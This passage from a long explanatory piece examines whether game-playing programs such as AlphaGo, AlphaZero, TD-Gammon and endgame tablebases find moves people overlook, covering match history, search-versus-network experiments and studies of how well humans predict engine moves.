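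One of the first things a human beginner learns in Go is the *ladder*, a chase in which one player keeps threatening to capture a group of stones while the other extends it in a zigzag across the board, until the group reaches safety or the edge. AlphaGo Zero learned ladders only late in its training, after it had learned much subtler ideas.

A program trained without human games found several of the sequences that people play, so these are very unlikely to be arbitrary habits. The sequences it abandoned are harder to interpret. If a sequence became less frequent, the program estimated that something else was better at that stage of training, against an opponent that was changing along with it. The difference may have been small, because repeated rounds of training can favour one of two almost equal sequences until the other nearly disappears from the games. A player who sees only the final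 frequencies could easily make the mistake of thinking that the old joseki had been refuted.

AlphaGo Zero won all 100 games of a match against the version of AlphaGo that had beaten Lee Sedol. The result does not show how much any particular corner sequence helped, if at all. By the end of training, AlphaGo Zero did not have to work out the new variations during a game, because its network played strongly even without a search.

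Wu has some evidence that the openings did matter. Around New Year 2017 a later version, AlphaGo Master, won 60 online games in a row against top professionals. In the *What was so great about Move 37* discussion, he writes that in many of those games, as far as current programs can tell, the human player was already in a very bad position by the end of the opening. He does not think such openings decide much between people. A small advantage matters a great deal when the strongest programs play the rest of the game, but human players make larger errors later that outweigh it. Some of the machine's preferences may therefore be correct but of little use to the people who copy them. Separate studies have examined how far professionals did copy them.

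### AlphaZero's chess

Chess programs had been beating world champions for years when AlphaZero arrived, so the surprise was partly at how differently it played from other machines. Conventional programs had a reputation for counting material, but an interview in Communications of the ACM describes AlphaZero sacrificing a lot of it for a long-term edge, in ways that shock chess players. Silver told MIT Technology Review in *How AlphaZero has rewritten the rules of game play on its own* (2019) that the program exhibits "the essence of creativity".

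The fullest account of this style is *Game Changer* (2019), by the grandmaster Matthew Sadler and the international player Natasha Regan. It includes chapters on two features of AlphaZero's play. One is sacrificing material not for an immediate attack but to leave the opponent's pieces short of room or time. The other is advancing the rook's pawn, which starts at the edge of the board, towards the enemy king. A pawn on the sixth rank next to a castled king takes away a square that the king may badly need much later. Pawns cannot move backwards, so a player who advances one that far has to be confident that it will not be lost.

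Both habits appear in a game from the 2017 match against Stockfish, one of ten that DeepMind published. AlphaZero, playing White, gave up a pawn within the first eight moves, and in return its pieces could move more freely. Between moves 31 and 42 it pushed its rook's pawn to h6, two squares in front of the corner where Stockfish kept its king. On move 45 Stockfish withdrew its queen to h8, the corner square next to its king.

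AlphaZero then gave up a rook for a knight, which left it with 21 points to Stockfish's 25 by Shannon's piece values. But the exchange gained time for AlphaZero's queen to cross the board, and on move 49 its remaining rook moved to f6. This blocked the only diagonal along which Stockfish's queen could leave the corner. If the queen moved one square, the pawn on h6 would capture it. If it took the rook, AlphaZero's queen would recapture. On move 56 Stockfish gave up its trapped queen for the rook, and AlphaZero won a few moves later.

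A non-player can follow all this once someone explains it, and so can any club player who replays the game. But seeing at move 31 that the pawn will be worth more on h6 than on its starting square takes exceptional skill. The underlying ideas were not new, however. Tigran Petrosian, world champion in the 1960s, was famous for giving up a rook for a knight or bishop to get a lasting positional advantage, and the Danish grandmaster Bent Larsen for pushing his rook's pawns. AlphaZero seems to have used such ideas more often than people did, and to have judged better when they worked. That is a real discovery about the value of known chess ideas, but it does not show that the moves were of a kind people had never played.

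Tord Romstad, one of Stockfish's original developers, objected to the conditions of its match against AlphaZero. He said the fixed limit of one minute per move put Stockfish at a disadvantage, because its developers had put much work into making it recognise critical moments and spend extra time on them. He also complained that the match used a year-old version of Stockfish, with too little memory for the number of processor threads it ran. Others noted that AlphaZero ran on Google's specialised chips and Stockfish on ordinary processors, which makes it hard to say what would count as equal hardware.

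*A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go*, which DeepMind published in 2018, reports a longer rematch between AlphaZero and Stockfish. Each program now had three hours per game plus 15 seconds per move, and could divide that time among its moves. Stockfish also had much more memory. AlphaZero won again, and it also beat a newer version of Stockfish and a version with a strong library of openings. The rematch answered the complaints about time and memory but not the one about hardware.

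The rematch showed that AlphaZero was stronger than Stockfish under reasonable conditions, but not whether its sacrifices were the reason. In 2020, Stockfish's developers added a neural network to evaluate positions, so the program would now assess material very differently if AlphaZero repeated those sacrifices.

### TD-Gammon

TD-Gammon, which learned backgammon by playing against itself, is the oldest and clearest case of a program changing an expert habit. Gerald Tesauro, a researcher at IBM, built it in the early 1990s. His *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon* (1995) describes how the program changed the way experts played certain opening rolls.

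In backgammon, each player rolls two dice to move 15 checkers around a track of 24 points. Each player numbers the points from 24 down to 1 towards home. If a player lands on a point where the opponent has a single checker, that checker goes back to the start.

Tesauro reports that most backgammon experts had switched to TD-Gammon's way of playing an opening roll of 4 and 1. Experts used to move one checker from point 13 to point 9 with the 4, and another from point 6 to point 5 with the 1. This left the second checker alone on a valuable point, where they hoped to cover it with another on the next turn and so form a block. But 15 of the opponent's 36 possible rolls (about 42%) would hit it, and a checker hit there loses 20 points of progress. TD-Gammon played the 4 the same way but used the 1 to move a rear checker from point 24 to point 23. That gave its rear checkers more ways to advance,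 and a checker hit on point 23 loses only two points of progress.

The backgammon evidence is better than any available for move 37. The opening position is always the same, so players often face the same decision. They can also compare the two plays directly with a rollout, which means making one play, finishing the game with random dice, repeating this thousands of times, and then doing the same for the other play. The average results show which play is better, at least for players about as good as whoever finishes the games. A mistaken habit in the program's later play might distort the comparison, but it would affect both averages, so some of the distortion would cancel out.

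TD-Gammon's advice was also worth taking seriously, since the former world champion Bill Robertie finished only one point ahead of it in a 40-game session. The program searched very little. Backgammon has 21 different dice rolls and often around 20 ways to play each, so the number of possibilities grows by a factor of several hundred per turn. The first version compared only the positions it could reach immediately, and later versions also considered the opponent's next turn. The program's advice on the opening came almost entirely from a network that had learned to evaluate positions over hundreds of thousands of games.

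The recommended move, advancing a rear checker by one point, was an ordinary play that any expert could have listed among the options. Experts had long preferred another play, but they gave it up once they had reason to. The case fits the claim that a machine can find better moves than experts play, but it does not fit well with the claims that experts cannot judge such moves and that finding them takes a deep search.

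### The moves that people remember

The public remembers only one of the 517 moves AlphaGo made in its five games against Lee. Commentators singled it out only after it was played, because it surprised them, and it became famous because AlphaGo went on to win. If Lee had won, the move might have been remembered as an example of how oddly computers play Go.

Between moves 87 and 101 of game four, which it lost, AlphaGo again made a series of moves that no strong player would have expected. Commentators, probably correctly, called them typical errors of programs that use Monte Carlo tree search. But if people call a program's surprising moves creative when it wins and errors when it loses, a collection of its creative moves cannot show how often surprising moves are good. To measure that, someone would have to choose positions by a fixed rule before knowing the result, and count the failures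 too. The ten chess games DeepMind published from AlphaZero's first match have the same drawback, because AlphaZero won all of them.

Winning a game is weak evidence that any particular move in it was good. In game five against Lee, AlphaGo won despite making what Hassabis called a "bad mistake" early on. Someone judging the moves by the result could have thought the mistake was a good move.

Games that a program plays against itself do not offer even this much guidance about whether a move is good. In *AlphaGo vs AlphaGo*, Fan Hui assures readers that White's 20th move in one such game is not a misprint. The move may well be excellent, but AlphaGo's win is not evidence of that, because AlphaGo also played the losing side.

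Expert commentary and analysis by stronger engines can help judge whether a move is good, and they have helped a good deal with AlphaGo's move 37, but both remain informed opinions. A definite answer exists only where someone has worked out every possible continuation, which in chess means positions with only a few pieces left.

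## Endgames solved completely by computer

Computers have worked out the correct result of every chess position with up to seven pieces, including the two kings, except for the rare positions where a player may still castle. An *endgame table* lists the outcome of each position when neither side makes a mistake, and usually how far away a win is. The entries are exact, so checking whether a move was good doesn't depend on a program's judgement. People published verdicts on many of these endings long before computers could check them, some as early as the ninth century, so the tables can show where the experts were wrong.

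### Working backwards from checkmate

Ken Thompson, a computer scientist at Bell Labs, began solving endgames in the late 1970s. *Play Chess with God* (Cox, 2008) explains that this was feasible because a few pieces allow relatively few positions, no matter how many move sequences connect them. *Multilinear Algebra and Chess Endgames* (Stiller, 1996) counts 462 × 62 × 61 × 60 × 59 positions, or about 6.2 billion, for a typical ending with six pieces and no pawns. One such ending contains a win that takes 262 moves. If each player had just ten choices per turn, there would be about 10⁵²³ sequences of that length.

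The method, called *retrograde analysis*, starts from the end of the game. Suppose White has a king and queen against a lone king.

1. List every way of placing the three pieces, once with White to move and once with Black to move.
2. Mark every checkmate as lost for Black. In one of them, White's king is on c6 and the queen on b7, with Black's king on b8.
3. Go back to White's move. White wins any position from which one move reaches a position marked as lost for Black. If the queen is on g7 and Black's king on b8, the queen goes to b7 and mates. If Black's king is on d8, the queen mates on d7.
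4. Go back to Black's move. Black has lost only if every legal move leads to a position already marked as a win for White. With the queen on g7 and Black's king on c8, the king can go only to b8 or d8, so Black has lost here too.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until a round adds nothing new. If White's king is on c5 instead and it is White's turn, the king can step to c6, so White wins in two moves.

White cannot force a win from any position that remains unmarked at the end. With a queen against a lone king, those positions are draws. *A Memory Efficient Retrograde Algorithm and Its Application To Chinese Chess Endgames* points out that when the other side also has winning chances, the program needs a separate calculation for the unmarked positions. A capture leads to an ending with fewer pieces, so the program has to solve the smaller endings first.

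Steps 3 and 4 apply the minimax rule to known results instead of a formula's scores, so the program can't overlook a move because it seems unlikely. A programming error could still corrupt a table, but a second program can check each entry against the entries for positions one move later, without any chess judgement.

People had reasoned backwards from checkmate before Thompson's tables, and Elkies (2001) includes this work in the tables' history. In the 1890s the mathematician Theodor Molien counted how many positions in one four-piece ending could be won in one move, in two moves, and so on.

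### Draws that turned out to be wins

The ending of two bishops against a knight is the best-known case in which the tables contradicted the experts. In 1851 Bernhard Horwitz and Josef Kling published a defence in which the weaker side's king and knight shelter near a corner. Players call this a *fortress* if the attacker cannot break it. Most players thought the ending was a draw, although in 1972 the endgame expert John Roycroft called it "controversial or unknown". In 1983 Thompson's computation showed that the bishops generally win, and an independent computation also contradicted Horwitz and Kling. The longest win takes 66 moves to capture the knight, and the longest mate takes 78.

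Against the corner defence, the side with the bishops needs 57 moves to win from one position that analysts had considered a draw for over a century. It first forces the defender out of the corner, and then has to play precisely to stop the defender from setting up the same defence in another corner.

At least one grandmaster had already won this ending without a table. In *Brace of bishops*, Keene describes winning it in a 17-hour game at a tournament in Alicante in 1975. A win against a human opponent could not settle whether the defence was sound, but it does show that a player could win the ending in practice.

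The ending of queen against two bishops had been considered a draw for even longer. Salvio judged it drawn in 1634, and Giovanni Lolli agreed in 1763. Thompson found that the queen usually wins, in up to 71 moves. The bishops do have a fortress, but the queen can normally keep them from reaching it. The analysts had overestimated how often the defender could set up this sound defence, whereas with two bishops against a knight they had thought a breakable defence was unbreakable. Both mistakes concern what the attacker can force over dozens of moves, which is hard to check by trying out plausible lines.

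Stiller's computation showed that a rook and bishop generally win against two knights, though the win can take 223 moves. Friedrich Amelung, a Latvian player who edited a newspaper chess column, had argued in the 1900s that the knights' defence was hopeless. Max Euwe, a mathematician and world champion, rejected this in his 1940 study of endings without pawns, and most standard works also called the ending a draw. Amelung had died in 1909, and later writers had largely forgotten his work.

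Sometimes a table proves that one move is better than all the others. In one position with a queen against two knights, White can force mate in 43 moves, but only by starting with the queen to c7. Many analysts had called the position a draw.

### Walter Browne against a perfect defence

Chess theorists had always known that a queen normally wins against a rook. In 1978 the American grandmaster Walter Browne tried to prove it against Belle, a chess machine that Thompson built with Joe Condon. Belle had the rook and defended with a complete table of the endgame. Browne had to win the rook or give mate within fifty moves, because a player may claim a draw after fifty moves by each side without a capture or a pawn move. With perfect play he would have needed 31. After 45 moves Browne saw that he would not win in time and conceded the draw.

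Browne studied the ending and tried again later that month from a different starting position. This time he captured the rook on the fiftieth move. DavidMMIX's *Browne v Belle* highlights the last 16 moves, in which Browne repeatedly used *zugzwang*, a situation where a player would be fine if allowed to pass but has to make a damaging move.

Rubery suggests in the newspaper column *Mark Rubery Chess* that the ending had seemed easier than it was because human defenders usually do not know how to make the win as difficult as possible. They had assumed that the rook should stay close to its king, but the tables show that it does better to move away at some point. Another strong defence puts the rook on the third row from the edge. In one such position, White can make quick progress only by pulling the queen back towards the centre.

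Browne knew that the queen should win but had trouble winning with it. He closed most of the gap within weeks by preparing, so he was able to learn what he had lacked at first. Players without that preparation have continued to have difficulty. In 2001 Peter Svidler, a leading grandmaster, reached a queen-against-rook position that he could have won in 13 moves, but he drew it under the fifty-move rule. The same position with colours reversed came up in a 2006 game between two other grandmasters, which was also drawn.

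### Mates that take hundreds of moves

The longest forced mate with six pieces takes 262 moves, in an ending of rook and knight against two knights. The longest known with seven pieces takes 549, and a supercomputer at Moscow State University found it in 2012. A partial search of eight-piece endings has since found a win that needs 584 moves just to capture the opponent's queen.

Tim Krabbé, a former championship player quoted by Cox, thought a grandmaster understood the moves of the 262-move win no better than someone who had learned chess the day before. He compared the experience to having the meaning of life revealed in Estonian. Stiller calls the analysis of such record positions "fairly impenetrable". These remarks are good evidence that experts could not explain the moves even when they knew every one was correct. The commentators' confusion over move 37 is weaker evidence of this,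 because they didn't know whether that move was good.

Some of the strangeness may come from how the tables rank winning moves. A table built to find the fastest win ranks a win in 199 moves above one in 200, though both are equally good in Shannon's sense. The ranking also depends on what the table counts. In one simple position, White can capture a rook at once and mate on the third move, or ignore the rook and mate on the second. A table that counts moves to the next capture ranks the first option higher, while one that counts moves to mate ranks the second higher. When a grandmaster cannot explain a move in a 262-move line, the move may be the only one that wins, or it may just win slightly faster.

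Some of the results in the tables make sense once explained, even for positions a person might never have constructed. Stiller's program found one with White's king on a1 and bishop on a2. White's knights on f8 and h7 protect each other and trap Black's rook on h8, while Black's king on c2 keeps White's king in the corner. If White's king reaches g7 first, it captures the rook. If Black's king gets there first, Black gives up the rook for one knight and takes the other with the king, leaving White with a bishop that can't force mate. With Black to move, the king on c2 has to let White's king out, and White wins the race. With White to move, only the bishop can move without losing a knight, and Black draws.

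Queen and pawn against queen is a more immediate problem for practical players because it can arise when both sides promote a pawn. Endgame tables show that many more of these positions are wins than people had thought, but the logic of the winning moves is still obscure.

The fifty-move rule limits how much these discoveries matter in tournaments. Most of the moves in a 549-move mate would never be played, because the defender could claim a draw first. In 1988 the chess federation FIDE allowed 75 moves in six endings where tables had revealed long wins, including two bishops against a knight, but it dropped the exceptions in 1992. The slowest wins with the two bishops are therefore draws in practice, although tables that ignore the rule still list them as wins.

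### How much of human theory survived

The endgame tables also confirmed much of what people already believed. The last column below gives the length of the longest win, counted up to the capture or mate that decides the game.

| Ending | Earlier human verdict | What the tables show | Longest win, in moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two bishops v knight | Draw, according to most players | General win | 66 |
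| Queen v two bishops | Draw | General win | 71 |
| Rook and bishop v two knights | Draw in most books, win according to Amelung | General win | 223 |
| Queen v rook | Win | Win | 31 |
| Rook and bishop v rook | Some wins take over fifty moves (Crosskill, 1864) | Confirmed | 59 |
| Two knights v pawn | Some wins take over fifty moves (Troitzky, 1934) | Confirmed | 115 |
| Two knights and bishop v rook | Normally a draw | Confirmed | 49 |

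Lolli was wrong about queen against two bishops in general, but he found a position in that ending where White draws if it is White's turn and wins if it is Black's. The computer showed that it is the only one. In 1991 Anatoly Karpov and Garry Kasparov reached two knights and a bishop against a rook, played on for another fifty moves and drew. Stiller later proved that further play could not have forced a win.

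These examples don't give a rate of agreement, because historians single out the interesting cases. The percentages in the tables don't give one either. In two knights and bishop against rook, White wins 53% of all positions with White to move, yet the ending is normally a draw. Many of those wins are in positions no player would allow, because White can capture something at once. Stiller says that "general win" has no precise definition, since it refers to whatever starting positions players regard as normal. It is therefore hard to judge whether an old manual's verdict is right without first deciding which positions its author had in mind.

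The clearest errors were also in endings that players hardly ever reach. A queen faces two minor pieces (bishops or knights) in about 0.08% of games, even counting those with pawns on the board, while a rook faces a rook in about 8.5%. Experts had centuries to study the rarer endings, but few had to play them. The tables show that there are good moves people did not know even with five pieces on the board. They are weaker evidence of how many such moves there are in the positions that experts practise every week.

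A more serious limit for planning is that the tables depend on listing every position. The seven-piece tables cover about 424 trillion positions and take up 18.4 terabytes in their most compact form. Eight-piece tables would cover about 38 quadrillion positions and take up perhaps 2,000 terabytes. The full game starts with 32 pieces, and no planner in a large domain could list everything that might happen. A program that searches forward during a game could not find a mate 500 moves away, and neither could a person.

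Modern chess engines play endgames so well that access to endgame tables improves their results only slightly. Their selective search and evaluation are evidently good enough for most of the endings that come up in their games, although the engines cannot reproduce the longest wins without the tables.

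## Experiments that separate search from learned judgement

The most direct way to measure what search adds during a game is to switch it off and have the network play the move its policy rates highest.

### Switching off the search

Silver and colleagues tested the version of AlphaGo Zero that had trained for 40 days, both with search and without it. They entered the full program and the network alone in a tournament with older Go programs. The full program, which had five seconds per move to search, reached an Elo rating of 5,185, compared with 3,055 for the network alone.

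A gap of 2,130 Elo points means the bare network would score about one point in 200,000 games against the full program. No tournament could measure such a score directly, so the gap has to be estimated from results against programs of intermediate strength. Ratings based only on games between versions of AlphaGo are unrealistically high, so Silver and colleagues included the matches against Fan Hui and Lee Sedol in their calculation.

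The bare network was still a strong player. Using a single pass per move and no search, it was rated only 89 points below the version of AlphaGo that beat Fan Hui in 2015. That older version had a rating of 3,144 and combined its networks with a large search on 176 graphics processors.

A better network also makes a program stronger when it uses search. Silver and colleagues trained networks of different designs on the same self-play games and gave each of them AlphaGo Zero's search. A newer type of network added over 600 Elo points, and merging the policy and value networks into one added about 600 more. The value of search depends on the network that guides it, so it makes little sense to credit search with a fixed percentage of a program's strength.

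*Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) found the same pattern in a small chess program. The program's rating rose from 1,658 without search to 3,251 with 100,000 searches per move, but the last tenfold increase in search added only 137 points. A much smaller network, trained to copy the original, reached 2,873 with 100,000 searches per move. This was 241 points below the original's rating with 10,000, so ten times as much search did not make up for the weaker network.

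### Trading training for search in Hex

In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) measured how much search a better-trained network can replace. He used Hex, in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of a diamond-shaped board. He trained about 200 networks with AlphaZero's method, on boards from 3 × 3 to 9 × 9. The program MoHex plays perfectly on boards this small, so Jones could measure how far each network fell short of perfect play.

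Training with ten times as much computation added about 500 Elo points, until the program came close to perfect play. Jones then took networks from different stages of training on the 9 × 9 board and varied their search during play from 1 position to 512. As *Broken Neural Scaling Laws* (2022) points out, the searches during training always had 64 positions, so differences in a single network's results came entirely from search during play.

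With ten times more training, a program could reach the same playing strength using about one-fifteenth of the computation during play. This relationship held down to the point where the program used only its network. For example, a program that had to examine 512 positions per move to reach a certain strength would need to examine about 34 with ten times the training, and two or three with a hundred times the training, if its network stayed the same size.

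The trade-off surprised Jones, who had expected the same improvement to take much less computation during play than during training. He suggests that a search only has to find a good move in one position, while training has to improve the network across all the positions that might arise.

The training itself included searches, so this is partly a trade between searching during training and searching during play. The amount of search during play that a given amount of training can replace may also be different in larger games. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) cites similar gains from training in Connect Four and Pentago, but those are small games too.

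### Grandmaster-level chess without search

Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) trained a chess network that uses no search during a game. It reached a rating of 2,895 in fast games against people on the website Lichess, which they describe as grandmaster level. Their paper, *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (first released as *Grandmaster-Level Chess Without Search*), looks like a counterexample to the idea that strong play needs search.

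However, the network learned from a program that searches. Ruoss and colleagues had Stockfish 16 search every legal move for 50 milliseconds in positions from 10 million human games. This produced 15.3 billion evaluations, which would have taken Stockfish about 24 years to do one after another. The network learned to predict Stockfish's estimate of the chance of winning after each move. In a game, it makes that prediction for every legal move, and the program plays the one with the highest estimate.

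The network could not have done this by memorising positions. Almost every chess game soon reaches a position that was not in the training data. The network solved 95.4% of the test puzzles, although only 1.33% of them started from a position in that data, so it had learned something general about what Stockfish's search would find.

*Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024), by Daniel Monroe and the Leela Chess Zero team, describes the work as distilling a search-based algorithm into a network. Ruoss and colleagues describe it similarly, and add that the method is unlikely to do much better than Stockfish, the engine that supplies the evaluations. A network trained this way might well play moves that surprise people, but Stockfish's search would probably have found them first.

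The network also earned its grandmaster rating only against people. Against other programs on Lichess, its rating was 2,299. The two groups of players may not be comparable, and programs may punish its occasional tactical mistakes more severely. People also tend to resign lost positions, while programs play on, and the network sometimes failed to finish the game. It rated a mate in three and a mate in five as equally certain wins, and could switch between them without completing either. To prevent this, the researchers had Stockfish choose the move whenever Stockfish and the network both rated all of the top five moves as winning.

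Ruoss and colleagues also tested AlphaZero and Leela Chess Zero with and without search. The table lists their results with the two described above. Ratings from different studies are on different scales, so only the gains from search are worth comparing, and only roughly.

| Program | Policy network alone | With search | Gain | Amount of search per move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero (Go) | 3,055 | 5,185 | 2,130 | 5 seconds |
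| *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* | 1,658 | 3,251 | 1,593 | 100,000 searches |
| AlphaZero (chess) | 1,777 | 2,470 | 693 | 400 simulations |
| Leela Chess Zero | 2,292 | 2,858 | 566 | 400 simulations |

The gains from search also depend on what counts as playing without it. If AlphaZero's value network chooses the moves instead of its policy network, the rating without search is 1,992, and the gain falls from 693 to 478. But the value network has to evaluate the position after each legal move, which is already a search one move deep.

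Newer networks play stronger chess without search, but they have not made search unnecessary. *Chessformer* (2026) describes a network with 191 million parameters, trained on the output of Leela Chess Zero. When the Leela team put this network into the full engine, with search, the engine won several elite computer tournaments in which Stockfish also played.

*Beyond Search-Imitation* (2026) argues that copying a program that searches is a poor way to train a player that will not search. The training games come from programs that search, so they contain few of the positions that a weaker player without search gets into. The paper proposes self-play in which the network plays without search and learns from the results.

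### Looking ahead inside the network

A network that makes only one pass per move may still work out what happens later in the game. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) looked for signs of this in Leela's policy network, which has 15 layers and keeps a separate set of internal numbers for each square of the board.

In one puzzle, White puts a knight on g6, Black has to capture it with a pawn, and White's rook gives checkmate on h4. A network that looked ahead would need information about h4 to choose the knight move, while one that relied on the general look of the position would have no particular use for it.

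The researchers started with 900,000 puzzles and kept 22,500 that Leela's network solved and a weaker version did not. They altered each position slightly, for example by adding a piece, so that the best move changed. Then, using a technique called *activation patching*, they ran the network on both positions and copied its numbers for a single square from the run on the altered position into the run on the original. If the network then became less likely to choose the right move, the original numbers for that square had held information it needed.

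In the tenth layer, patching the square where the player's next move would land reduced the probability of the correct first move by the equivalent of a fall from 50% to 13%. Patching any other square not directly involved in the first move or the alteration had an effect equivalent, at most, to a fall from 50% to about 37%.

The researchers also found a part of the network that often carries information from the later move's square to the first move's square. They could switch off this connection by setting to zero one of the about 1.5 million numbers that control the flow of information between squares. In more than a tenth of the puzzles, this had an effect at least as large as a fall from 50% to 18%. They then trained a simple model to read the network's internal numbers, and it predicted with 92% accuracy where the later move would land. The same method was only 15% accurate on a network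 with random weights.

This is strong evidence that the network looks ahead in some positions, but Jenner and colleagues had chosen puzzles where look-ahead was likely. In 83% of them, the opponent replied on the square where the first move had landed, usually to capture a sacrificed piece. The results were weaker in the rest. The researchers also followed only one line of play, so they did not show that the network compares alternatives, as a search does. The network had learned from searches run with an earlier version of itself.

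*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) reports that the network can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead, and that its look-ahead covers more than one sequence of moves. This behavior depends heavily on the position. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) argues that learned priors can override the look-ahead, so its results may not determine the move the network plays.

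Programs rated without search may therefore still plan a little. However, they cannot keep looking ahead for as long as the clock allows, because a network does the same amount of computation for every move.

### Does search make play less human?

Search could make a program much stronger without making its moves more unusual. In Silver and colleagues' comparison, the self-trained network agreed with professionals' moves less often than the human-trained network, even without search. This suggests that much of AlphaGo Zero's difference from people was already in its network before any search.

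That difference is also fairly small. The human-trained network had learned from amateur games on a Go server, and it correctly predicted 60.4% of the moves in other games from that server. Its accuracy fell by 6.1 points when it predicted professionals' moves, more than the 5.3-point difference between the two networks. The self-trained network beat the human-trained one when both used search, so adding search to judgement learned from human games was not enough to match what the other network had learned from self-play.

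In *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (2021), Jacob, Wu and colleagues tested the effect of search more directly by adding it to networks that imitate people. For chess they used Maia, a family of networks that each imitate Lichess players of a particular rating. For Go they trained a network on about 73,000 professional games. The search ran only 50 simulations per move. They varied the constant c in the selection score; a higher c keeps the search closer to the network's human-like priors.

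| Setting | Agreement with chess players rated about 1900 | Agreement with Go professionals |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 53.2% | 57.8% |
| c = 10 | 53.6% | 58.1% |
| c = 5 | 54.0% | 58.3% |
| c = 2 | 54.3% | 58.5% |
| c = 1 | 53.8% | 58.1% |
| c = 0.5 | 52.4% | 57.1% |

Most search settings made the program both stronger and better at predicting people's moves. With some of them, it won over 90% of its games against the same network without search and matched people's moves more often than that network did. A likely reason is that people also look ahead, so a network that only imitates their moves misses part of how they choose them. In chess, search improved the predictions most for stronger players, which fits this explanation. The program matched people's moves less often than the network alone only when the search had the most freedom.

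Ordinary search therefore does not necessarily lead away from human play. But these searches were tiny, and their priors and evaluations came from human games. A search with millions of simulations and a self-trained value network has much more opportunity to depart from human play.

Jacob and colleagues saw a larger departure in Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players give their orders at the same time. They used a version without negotiation. Unrestricted search scored well there but was poor at predicting human orders, so they designed a search that maximises

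expected score − λ · (distance from the human policy)

The human policy is the imitation network's probabilities, and λ sets the penalty for departing from them. If the values of the moves stay fixed, each move's final probability is proportional to its human probability times e^(value/λ).

Applying this formula to the earlier example shows how λ affects a good move that people rarely play. Move A has a prior of 50% and a value of 0.50, while move B has a prior of 0.01% and a value of 0.60. Before the search, A is 5,000 times as likely as B. With λ at 0.1, A is still about 1,800 times as likely. With λ at 0.01, B becomes about four times as likely as A. A search held close to human play can improve on people's choices among familiar moves but still almost never play B.

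In Diplomacy, search with a λ of 0.1 matched human orders about as often as the imitation network did and scored 1.4 times as much. With a λ of 0.001, it beat unrestricted search by about 5% in score and 6% in agreement with human orders. Staying slightly closer to human play made the program stronger, perhaps because its six opponents in each game were copies of the imitation network. Two programs trained by self-play matched only 29.1% and 37.8% of human orders.

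### Search during play or search during training

The experiments suggest that search and learned judgement both add to playing strength. Every program in the table lost hundreds or thousands of Elo points when its search was switched off, and the strongest networks had all learned from searches. But a network can also improve a good deal without search. Dean notes that AlphaGo's imitation network won only 11% of its games against Pachi. Self-play raised that to 85% without tree search in training or play, a gain of about 660 points by the Elo formula.

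The evidence that search produces unfamiliar moves is weaker. Search during play probably mattered for AlphaGo's move 37, but AlphaGo Zero's network had already moved away from human play before any search during play. Search during training and the absence of human games both helped to produce that network, and the comparison does not separate their effects. The claim that search finds moves people overlook is therefore easier to defend if "search" includes the searches done in training.

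A better test, which none of these experiments ran, would be to train two networks by self-play, one with search and one without, then compare their moves in the same positions with search on and off. Researchers would also have to check whether the unusual moves were good, ideally in solved endgames.

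## Studies of whether people can predict, judge and learn machine moves

Someone trying to guess a chess engine's next move can often do no better than name the move they would play themselves. The accuracy of that guess depends on how often engines and people choose the same move, which researchers have counted over millions of positions.

### How often engines and people agree

*Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg, 2020) used Lichess games between players of similar strength, in nine rating bands from 1100 to 1900. The average rating on the site was about 1525, so most of these players were amateurs. The researchers left out each side's first five moves, which players often know by heart, and any move made with less than 30 seconds on the clock. This left about 500,000 positions in each band.

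Stockfish chose the same move as the human player in 33–41% of positions, depending mainly on how far ahead it searched and how strong the players were. The strongest version of Leela Chess Zero matched the human move in 46% of positions, and the best of the Maia networks, which learn from human games, matched it in 52.9%.

Leela disagreed with people more than half the time, but two other results in the paper make it doubtful that its play is alien. Leela agreed with people more often as it got stronger. The weakest of five versions matched at most 26% of their moves, and the next four matched up to 31%, 37%, 40% and 46%. The strongest Leela and the strongest Stockfish also chose the same move in only 47% of positions, about as often as Leela agreed with players rated 1900.

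Many chess positions offer several reasonable moves, so two players can disagree half the time without either playing anything strange. Leela and Maia both matched people's moves more often when one move was much better than the next best, which means that much of the disagreement occurs in positions where the choice matters least.

Strong players probably agree with engines more often than these amateurs did. The strongest engines matched the moves of players rated 1900 more often than those of players rated 1100. When the researchers added players rated up to 2500, the engines began to approach the match rate of Maia, which was trained only on games from the nine rating bands. But the claim about search concerns experts, and the study did not test grandmasters.

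Maia predicts moves without searching. When McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg added a search of ten simulations, its accuracy fell by 5 to 10 percentage points. Jacob and colleagues later found that a small search could improve Maia's predictions slightly if it stayed close to the network's human-like priors.

The newer predictors are more accurate. *Maia-2* (2024) describes a single network that covers all skill levels. *Chessformer* introduces Maia-3 and compares it with earlier predictors on 884,049 positions from fast Lichess games. The original Maia predicted 51.6% of the moves, Maia-2 52.0% and Maia-3 57.1%. Another network, Allie, processes a game as a sequence of moves, much as a language model processes words. It predicted 55.9% with search and 55.7% without.

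Maia-3 predicted people's moves noticeably better when it received the previous seven positions as well as the current one. People follow plans, so their earlier moves give clues to what they will do next, though a program looking only for the best move would hardly need them. *Matilda* (2026) cites work that adjusted Maia to individual players and gained another four or five points, but only for players with at least 5,000 recorded games.

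A model whose first choice often matches the move people play can't necessarily tell how likely they are to play very rare moves. The same is true of the network behind the estimate for move 37.

### Human chess concepts inside AlphaZero

Researchers can also compare programs with people by looking for human concepts inside a program's network. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), including the former world champion Vladimir Kramnik, did this in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*. They used the parts of Stockfish's old scoring formula, such as king safety and piece mobility, and added 116 concepts of their own, such as whether a player still has both bishops.

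For each concept, the researchers trained a *probe*, a simple formula meant to predict the concept from a weighted sum of the network's internal numbers. They fitted the probes on up to 100,000 positions from human games and tested them on other positions. They did the same with the network before training. If a probe works only on the trained network, training has made that information easier to read.

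The probes recovered many of the concepts with high but imperfect accuracy, although AlphaZero had never seen a human game. The researchers also predicted the network's evaluations from how many more of each kind of piece one side had. The resulting piece values, measured in pawns, settled close to the ones beginners learn.

AlphaZero's knowledge overlaps a good deal with that of human players. A probe can show that the network contains information, but not that the network uses it to choose moves. The study also examined only the network, not the search that AlphaZero runs during a game.

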